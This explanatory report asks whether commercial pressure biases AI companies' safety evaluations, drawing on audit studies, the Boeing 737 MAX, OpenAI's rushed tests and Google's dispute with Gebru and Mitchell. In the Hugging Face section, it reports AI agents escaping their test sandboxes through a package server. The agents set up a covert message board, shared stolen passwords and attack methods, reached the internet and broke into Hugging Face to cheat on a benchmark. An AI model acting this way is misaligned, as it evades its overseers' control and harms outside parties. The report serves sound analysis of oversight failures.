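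The agents were about equally biased whether they received a fixed fee, a payment tied to the client's gains or a chance of future work. With only 56 agents, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay. In a third experiment, again with 112 people, agents who had got to know their clients did not differ significantly from agents who had never met them. Taking a side was apparently enough to bias people, even without a financial reason.

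This is evidence for the motivated reasoning described earlier, and it suggests that an AI company could not make its testers impartial just by paying them in salary instead of shares. A tester who feels responsible for a successful launch might still lean towards approval.

The accuracy bonus failed in this experiment, but the Gujarat reform, which also included one, worked well. The size of the bonus may partly explain the difference, but the kind of error probably matters more. Auditors who have been inventing readings can start taking real ones, but people find it much harder to correct a judgement they sincerely believe, even for a larger reward.

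### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a common and inexpensive remedy, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this in an experiment with 147 students (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005).

Some of the students had to estimate the value of coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from a distance of three feet. They earned more for accurate estimates. Others, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. In one group the advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, but in the other two they earned more if it was too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to the estimators in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results:

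| | Adviser gained from accuracy | Adviser gained from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gained from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by about $4. The estimators trusted the advice less, but the average gap between it and their estimates grew by only about $2.50. The last group's average estimate was very close to the true average, but the individual estimates were further off, some too high and others too low.

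The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second study in which 261 people advised on or estimated house prices. On average, advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, while those with one suggested about $236,000 when it was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed.

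The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure because they may expect the other person to discount the advice, or may feel less guilty once they have given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments.

Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or when the people they misled could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In medicine, a biased recommendation is often plausible, and the doctor may believe it. Reputation may not be a reliable safeguard either. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that advisers with reputations showed little bias until disclosure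 was introduced.

An AI company's evaluation report is more like the medical case than the obvious lie. If it disclosed that the testers own shares in the company, readers would know to be careful, but not how far to adjust the result.

### Employees who certify for the regulator

AI companies mostly use their own staff as evaluators, as Boeing did when it sought approval for its 737 MAX airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

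The main official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. According to AirInsight, the committee found that delegating these checks created "inherent conflicts of interest", and it documented several cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some instances, Business Jet Traveler reported, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

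The committee also described pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule because Boeing was competing with Airbus, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The FAA was supposed to check Boeing independently, but its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS, a piece of flight-control software. Good Morning America reported that the committee concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, and that it had played down the software's novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

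Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, accepted that the system could improve but denied that it was broken. In a statement quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the agency said its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs".

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they began with the 737 MAX, a model that had already crashed twice. Their findings show how a conflict of interest can keep a warning from reaching the regulator, but not how often this happens. Many other aircraft have gone through delegated checks, and the staff did not compare the 737 MAX with those that flew safely.

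### What carries over to AI

Evaluators in quite different settings favoured whoever hired or employed them, and AI evaluators probably do too. The 29% figure does not carry over to AI, however, and there is no simple way to calculate an equivalent, partly because AI has no agreed standard of measurement. In Gujarat, auditors and checkers used the same methods and compared their readings with a legal limit, so a false report was easy to recognise. When a second team gets a much higher score on an AI test through better elicitation, as happened with Meta's cybersecurity tests, the first team may still have been honest. The accountants are probably a better guide than the pollution auditors because, like AI evaluators, they had to make judgements where the rules were unclear.

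There are also too few AI evaluations for a study like Cochrane's. To reliably detect a difference between favourable rates of 60% and 76%, researchers would need about 130 evaluations of each kind. At one major release every 110 days, a single developer would take 39 years to produce 130. Pooling evaluations from several developers would take less time, but it would combine companies that test for different things. The lack of statistical proof of bias in AI evaluations is therefore weak evidence that they are unbiased.

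Having few evaluators could help, because each has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues make this point about audit markets, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, so the researchers could assign them at random. Random assignment would be harder with the few organisations able to test the most capable AI models.

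AI products also change quickly. In Gujarat, half of the rechecks in the reformed system took place within ten days of the audit, and a factory is unlikely to have changed much in that time. A developer can update a model or give it new tools within weeks, so a later test may give a different result because the model has changed. But checks can also fail on a stable product, as they did on the 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967.

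An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories a year, so it would have lost only part of its income if one client dropped it. An AI company's tester, as an employee, may lose a whole salary. Boeing's representatives also had a formal role on behalf of the regulator, which AI companies' testers generally lack.

Invented results are less likely in AI than in Gujarat's factory audits, because an AI company needs to know what its model can do, while a factory could buy an audit merely to satisfy the law. The more plausible risks are the ones found in drug research and at Boeing, where companies tested questions that suited them, drew overly favorable conclusions or kept warnings internal.

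## Has commercial pressure affected AI companies' risk evaluations?

People who test AI models have faced commercial pressure, and on several occasions it appears to have shortened or weakened their tests. There is much less evidence that it changed a result. A hurried team can still get the right answer, so an employee's account of pressure does not establish that an evaluation was wrong. Establishing that requires comparing the company's finding with a later or better test of the same model, which outsiders can rarely do.

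Most of the documented cases concern OpenAI, partly because many of its current and former employees have talked to reporters. Other companies may have had similar problems that nobody has described in public.

### Hurried tests and late reports, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. A Deployment Safety Board that it shared with OpenAI was supposed to approve such tests in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version and that the board had approved this only afterwards. It is unclear why the companies skipped this check, and the board might well have approved the test if they had asked.

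The pressure is easier to see with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that the safety team had squeezed its tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* described the story as the latest in a growing list of complaints about the company's safety procedures. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

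In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to its sources, the people testing GPT-4o worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. Their first results, based on incomplete data, indicated that the model was safe enough to release, but an analysis after the launch found that it was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. This is the clearest claim from before 2026 that haste changed the result of an evaluation.

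The Journal's account is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI published. The system card, which appeared 87 days after the launch, rated persuasion as a medium risk, and OpenAI's framework at the time permitted release at medium. Perhaps the later analysis only raised the rating from low to medium, in which case the rushed result was wrong but the release decision would have been the same. The Journal's sources seem to have meant something more serious. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025.

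That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had about six months to evaluate GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This is a fair reply for tests that a computer can run and score overnight, but it is less convincing for elicitation by experts, who need time to learn what a new model can do.

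Some system cards also came out late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. The companies may have finished their tests before each launch, so a late card is poor evidence that the tests suffered. But until a card came out, the public was using a model whose safety tests outsiders could not examine. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it.

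Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the "communications and lobbying wings of OpenAI" had an "increasing amount of influence" over which research on the risks of advanced AI was considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Some companies' safety frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's October 2024 policy let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

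The reasoning is sound for a single release, because one company's safeguards prevent little harm if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. But the company profits from judging the rival's safeguards to be inadequate. Several companies with such clauses could also keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this process but not prevent it, since each step could be small.

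| Practice | What the evidence shows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | A skipped review, for unknown reasons | OpenAI's leaders may still decide without their internal review group |
| Rushed tests of GPT-4o | Pressure and shortened tests; a changed result, according to anonymous insiders | Executives were still urging speed in 2026 |
| Days of testing instead of months | Shortened tests | Not universal: OpenAI tested Astra for more than three weeks |
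| Late or missing system cards | Late publication, with no known effect on the tests | Californian law forbids it for new frontier models; Astra's card came out on launch day |
| Rival-release clauses | Permission to weaken safeguards | OpenAI's 2025 framework has one, but the company was rewriting it in August; Anthropic replaced its policy in February |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

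Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees e-mailed the company's top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them in September, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

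OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the executives who received warnings, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Employees told the Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, according to Yang Liang's Chinese summary of the article for DoNews (2026).

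This evidence of pressure is unusually direct because the executives gave the launch date as their reason in writing. In most of the earlier cases, employees inferred that the launch date was driving the tests.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, is the main source for what happened next. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a program that supplied the agents with approved software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

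Agents had already discovered this in May, while OpenAI was training them. One of them needed a file that it could not get, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. Others found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board on which agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged requests, passwords and methods of attack. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

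| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents tricked Artifactory into connecting them to the internet | A team noticed the message board and the internet access at around this time, but the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; those on call advised that the test need not stop |
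| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked Artifactory out, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | It took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | It did not detect the activity until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible |
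| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory accounts | It stopped the tests, made the connection and told Hugging Face |

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face passwords that their owners had accidentally exposed online and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

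Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they should have.

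The two employees had complained about monitoring, and before the incident OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI was already using it on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

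The models also lacked the protections in customers' versions, such as filters that block dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky actions. Removing the filters is a normal part of elicitation, but switching off monitoring is not, since monitoring software can alert a person during a test without lowering the score. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American he was surprised that OpenAI had not previously monitored whole sequences of an agent's actions, which he thinks should be standard. Another expert told the magazine that the testing itself was "totally normal".

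### How far commercial pressure explains the incident

The e-mails and the attack involve the same weakness, but this does not show that the rush to release caused the attack. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, whereas the executives' reply concerned models with a launch date. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller role in the attack.

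An internal model may escape some scrutiny because it will not be sold. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules might not cover such a model.

Some of the failures look more like disorganisation than commercial calculation. On-call staff, rather than executives, advised on 27 June that the test could continue, and OpenAI has not attributed that advice to a deadline. When the leaders handling the July outage let testing resume, they did not know what another team had seen in May. Rushing makes unclear procedures more likely, but so does rapid growth. OpenAI is now drawing up rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

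The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports another explanation, that OpenAI underestimated how good its models were at hacking. This could be an honest mistake, since nobody had seen a group of AI agents do anything like it before. It could also be motivated reasoning, since a low estimate let OpenAI avoid the cost of extra monitoring. OpenAI's own explanation is that it had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents rather than research. By August, Brockman had also taken charge of OpenAI's most profitable products, so he now has a large interest in sales as well as a large say over security.

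Agents that cheated on ExploitGym could find the right answer by reading public code, and OpenAI's scoring did not check how they had found it. The lack of monitoring therefore made the scores less reliable, but cheating would have made the models look more dangerous. A company eager to release its models would want them to look safer, which is a reason to doubt that anyone left the tests unmonitored to get a favorable result.

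More importantly, OpenAI may have put the models in too low a risk category. Days after the disclosure, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own safety framework required it to pause their development. OpenAI's description of the attack supports them. It wrote that the agents had found unknown flaws and broken into well-defended systems without human direction, which is close to the framework's definition of Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, five days after linking it to the attack on Hugging Face. If the experts were right, testing under the framework should have led OpenAI to pause before the attack.

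*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November 2026 Reuters story published by AsiaOne, provides further evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had been raising security concerns with top executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that the leadership cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One worry was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

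These complaints are mostly about espionage and theft, not risk evaluations. They make it more plausible that executives would put speed before monitoring, but they do not show that any test was altered. The sources are anonymous, and people who felt ignored may be more willing to talk than those who were satisfied. OpenAI said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store did not contain the models. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

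OpenAI replied to the Times in general terms, saying that it takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, accepted that the company needed to improve faster. In the accounts that quote him, he did not deny that the executives had sent the reply about release dates.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the fullest defence in his interview with MIT Technology Review. He described the known breakouts as accidents that happened while his teams were testing experimental models. He said they came from a single cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. He also said that the company now monitored all training runs, that it had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training to safety work, and that its research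 and security teams handed problems to each other faster.

If Chen is right, the problem was a bad procedure and OpenAI has fixed it. His account fits the technical report well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the procedure after a warning from two employees. The fix was also incomplete. On the day of the interview, OpenAI published a report on another breakout, the first since it introduced its preventive measures, in which agents again reached the internet without permission.

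### Pauses, withheld models and damaging disclosures

OpenAI has also acted against its commercial interests. Before the Hugging Face attack was public, for example, it withdrew access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported this on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

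In this case, a concern raised by monitoring led to a pause without any outside scandal. But the pause probably cost OpenAI little money, because the model was in limited internal use and had no paying customers. The episode also makes the lack of monitoring on ExploitGym harder to excuse, since OpenAI evidently knew by then how useful monitoring could be.

OpenAI took the costlier steps later. In August it announced it had paused some of its training for two weeks, which Fortune described as the first time it had halted any part of AI development over safety. In late September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also suspended the release of GPT-6.1, according to Yang. A company that always put revenue first would not have taken these steps, although by then OpenAI also had to reassure regulators, customers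 and future shareholders.

Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's August warning about the model followed the framework, but it came 17 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. No one knows whether OpenAI would have read ambiguous results as cautiously in June.

OpenAI has also published findings that damage it. Without the technical report, outsiders would probably not know that staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators, including the evaluation organisation METR, which took no payment. However, METR (2026) did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's response to them.

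OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret, though. It contacted Hugging Face with its suspicions on 20 July, but Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI was slower to disclose incidents that others were less likely to discover. Its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and it confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Some employees had known about the hijacking for weeks. The Australian government said that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system.

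Even the voluntary disclosures have met with suspicion. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", because an attack by a company's own models also advertises how capable they are. That may explain the announcement's tone, but it doesn't explain the technical report well, since the report's details about ignored alerts are unlikely to impress customers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that by early October OpenAI had also dismissed three safety staff involved in the investigation.

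Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models shortly after OpenAI did, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Google and Meta have since admitted to breakouts too. A company can admit to a problem more easily when a rival has just done so, because it no longer stands out. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards of May 2025 are a better example of caution without a preceding scandal, though the company could afford them. It also withheld a powerful model in 2026, the one critics accused it of hyping.

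Together these cases suggest that the conflict of interest is partly contained. Both companies have made moderate sacrifices in response to their own evidence, before anyone outside was harmed. But at OpenAI, the known pauses that slowed major training runs all followed the Hugging Face attack. Employees had asked the company months earlier to strengthen the safeguards that failed in that attack, when doing so might have delayed a release.

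Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI hoped to set a norm for the industry but would not let its restraint leave it far behind the frontier. By then, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had also called for slower development. If the companies all slowed down together, each would lose less business by waiting for a proper test, but none can count on the others to slow down.

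## Why did Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lose their jobs at Google?

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after Google ordered her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of language models. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says the company fired her. Mitchell then searched her work e-mail for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and the company dismissed her in February 2021. Google says Mitchell took confidential documents, while her lawyers linked her dismissal to her complaints about race and gender.

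### What the Ethical AI team did

Mitchell founded the team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as its co-leader in September 2018. By then Gebru was known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, which found that commercial software for detecting gender from photos was nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. Microsoft, where Gebru worked at the time of the study, made one of the products they tested. Its research lab nevertheless promoted newspaper coverage of the study on its homepage, according to the fullest account of the dispute, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021).

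The team of about a dozen people mainly did research, but it also changed some Google products. Gmail's suggested replies used to assume that an engineer was a "he", and the developers removed gendered pronouns after a team member raised the problem. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to public figures and to offer it only to vetted media companies. Google gave up revenue by doing this, since Microsoft and Amazon sold such services to almost anyone. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven others introduced the model card, a short public description of what a model does well and badly. The system cards that AI companies now publish serve a similar purpose.

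Google had therefore accepted some ethics work that cost it money, but the 2020 paper was about large language models, which the company was building into its main product, its search engine.

### What the paper argues

In September 2020, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together. They brought in Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) survey existing research and ask whether language models, which learn to predict text, have become too big. They report no new experiments.

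"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the energy and money needed to train language models. An earlier study estimated that training one model, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times what the average person causes in a year. A single training run of BERT, a Google language model, used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues object that the benefits go mostly to rich people while climate change hurts poor countries first. The financial cost also keeps smaller institutions out of the research.

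Their second concern is that nobody knows what is in the training data. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the internet, but the people who write there are not representative of humanity. OpenAI chose the training text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, a discussion site whose American users were 67% male in a 2016 survey. Filtering can make the data even less representative. One common filter discards every page that contains any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which removes many pages written by gay and transgender people. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as developers can document.

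Models trained on such text also pick up its prejudices. Researchers had found, for example, that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Testing for bias helps, but the testers must know in advance which groups to check, and the automated tools that score the text can be biased themselves.

The last argument gave the paper its title. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model strings words together based on how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means governed by probability.) People naturally look for meaning in fluent text, so they may trust a model that is wrong. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues also warned that extremists could use models to fill recruitment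 sites with convincing messages. They argued that researchers were spending too much effort on getting models to pass language tests and too little on finding out whether the models understood anything.

Google had an obvious interest in these questions. In October 2019 it had announced that BERT was improving its search engine, and when a journalist asked whether the advertising team also used BERT, an executive replied, "I'm sure they must be applying it." The paper mentions BERT more than a dozen times. It also discusses OpenAI's GPT-3, but the two largest models listed in the published version are Google's.

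### From submission to exit

Google's managers knew about the paper early. In October, Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, that she was drafting it, and he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The authors submitted the paper to a conference on fairness in computing that month, according to Sánchez García and Gasser's *Stochastic Parrots*.

The two sides disagree about whether the authors followed Google's publication review, the internal approval its researchers need before publishing. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' e-mails to staff. Dean wrote that the reviewers require two weeks but received the paper a day before the conference deadline, and that someone approved it without waiting for their comments. A group from several departments then reviewed it and found that it "ignored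 too much relevant research". Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and that in two months they had sent her only requests for updates. She had also asked more than 30 researchers for comments.

Both accounts may be accurate, since telling the policy staff about a paper is not the same as submitting it for review. In both, Google approved the paper first and objected later. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

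On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the 27th. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders were among those who had found the paper unacceptable. Kacholia gave the written objections to Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, but allowed him only to read them aloud to Gebru. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper was too bleak and that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

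Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. Kacholia responded on 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

The next day Gebru sent two e-mails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to settle her team. In the second, to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI laboratory and their supporters, she described the order to withdraw the paper as silencing. She told colleagues who were writing about the lack of women at Google to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", and suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

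Kacholia rejected the offer on 2 December and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru, who was on holiday, first heard the news from a member of her team. Dean told staff the following day, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru told NPR (2020) that she "obviously didn't" resign.

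Gebru's e-mail setting out her conditions had not been published when Data Center Dynamics covered the story, but her summary of it largely agrees with Google's. She had offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and ended her employment immediately. Kacholia's message also criticised her conduct, which would have been unnecessary if Google had only been accepting a resignation. "Dismissal" therefore seems the better word, although Gebru had put her own job at risk.

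### The paper or the dispute over diversity

Google made two decisions, to block the paper and to end Gebru's employment, and it may have had different reasons for each.

Dean said he blocked the paper because of its quality, objecting that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He had a point about energy. The 284 tonnes came from an unusual procedure, and by the same study's figures a single training run of BERT emitted less than a four-hundredth as much. But MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found that it cited 128 works, including some of the kind Dean said was missing. Authors can normally fix such gaps by revising, as Gebru had offered to do. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper, although by then they probably knew from the publicity who wrote it.

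Commercial interest better explains why Google demanded the paper's withdrawal. If Gebru's notes are accurate, the written objections included a defence of Google's products, which is unrelated to missing citations. A Google employee with experience of publication review told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. But the paper mostly repeated published findings, so blocking it would have hidden little. An academic who read it after submission called it "middle of the road".

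Some people suspected a rivalry within Google instead. Other teams working on responsible AI had closer ties to the product departments and may have felt that Gebru's team was intruding. In September, 40 employees had met to discuss the future of language models. Two of those teams attended, but Gebru's was not invited. Outsiders cannot rule out a rivalry because they still don't know who decided against the paper.

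The decision to end Gebru's employment followed earlier disputes over Google's treatment of women. Gebru has said that she was the company's first Black woman research scientist. Two months after joining, she took part in a staff walkout over how the company treated women, and in 2019 she helped circulate a document about how its research teams treated them. She and another woman also warned Dean that a colleague had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After Google dismissed him, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. In her last message to the mailing list, Gebru complained that women made up only about 14% of the research organisation's new hires that year, compared with 39% of Bengio's new hires.

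Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and recalled a heated argument in the summer of 2020 that began when others ignored her warning about racist output from a language model. Gebru agrees the argument was heated but thinks it did some good. According to Google, managers were guarded about their objections to the paper partly because they feared she would spread them around the company.

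Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she did not think her departure was "just about this paper". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into it and said he regretted that a prominent Black woman had left unhappily. She replied that he should not portray her as an "angry Black woman", the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

If Google removed Gebru because she complained about discrimination, this may still have been retaliation, but it is weaker evidence about whether companies suppress research on the risks of AI. Her complaints and the paper may also have both contributed. Other researchers at Google said they could usually negotiate when managers objected to a paper, and managers who already saw Gebru as a troublemaker may have been less willing to negotiate with her. The dispute over the paper led to the two e-mails, and Google gave one of them as a reason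 for ending her employment immediately.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described an additional stage of publication review that employees said had begun in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they studied certain subjects, such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The list of sensitive topics included China, Israel, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

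Reuters found that Google had asked authors of at least three papers to avoid presenting its technology in a negative light:

| Subject of the paper | What the draft contained | What the company's review changed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation | The published paper says that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors removed all references to Google products |
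| AI for understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | The authors softened the reference |
| Language models that reveal their training data | Possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | The authors removed the legal risks |

A senior manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in the first paper, but said they need not hide from the real challenges. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 e-mails over the third paper. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal message, probably about the same paper, that the lawyers' changes were like "Big Brother stepping in".

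The third change is the easiest to defend, because computer scientists are not experts in copyright law and an opponent could quote their opinion in court. The first is much harder, since it replaced a warning with a claimed benefit and readers had no way of knowing about the change. Dean said that Google had more than 1,000 research projects in the previous year, including over 200 papers on responsible AI, so three cases do not show how common such changes were.

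Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review. She told MIT Technology Review that public relations and policy staff had watered down her team's results before and she had expected them to do it again. An order to withdraw a paper went further than anything in the three cases Reuters described.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help Google argue that it could police itself. Four researchers criticised Google in a Reuters article of 23 December, but Reuters named only Mitchell, who warned of "a serious problem of censorship".

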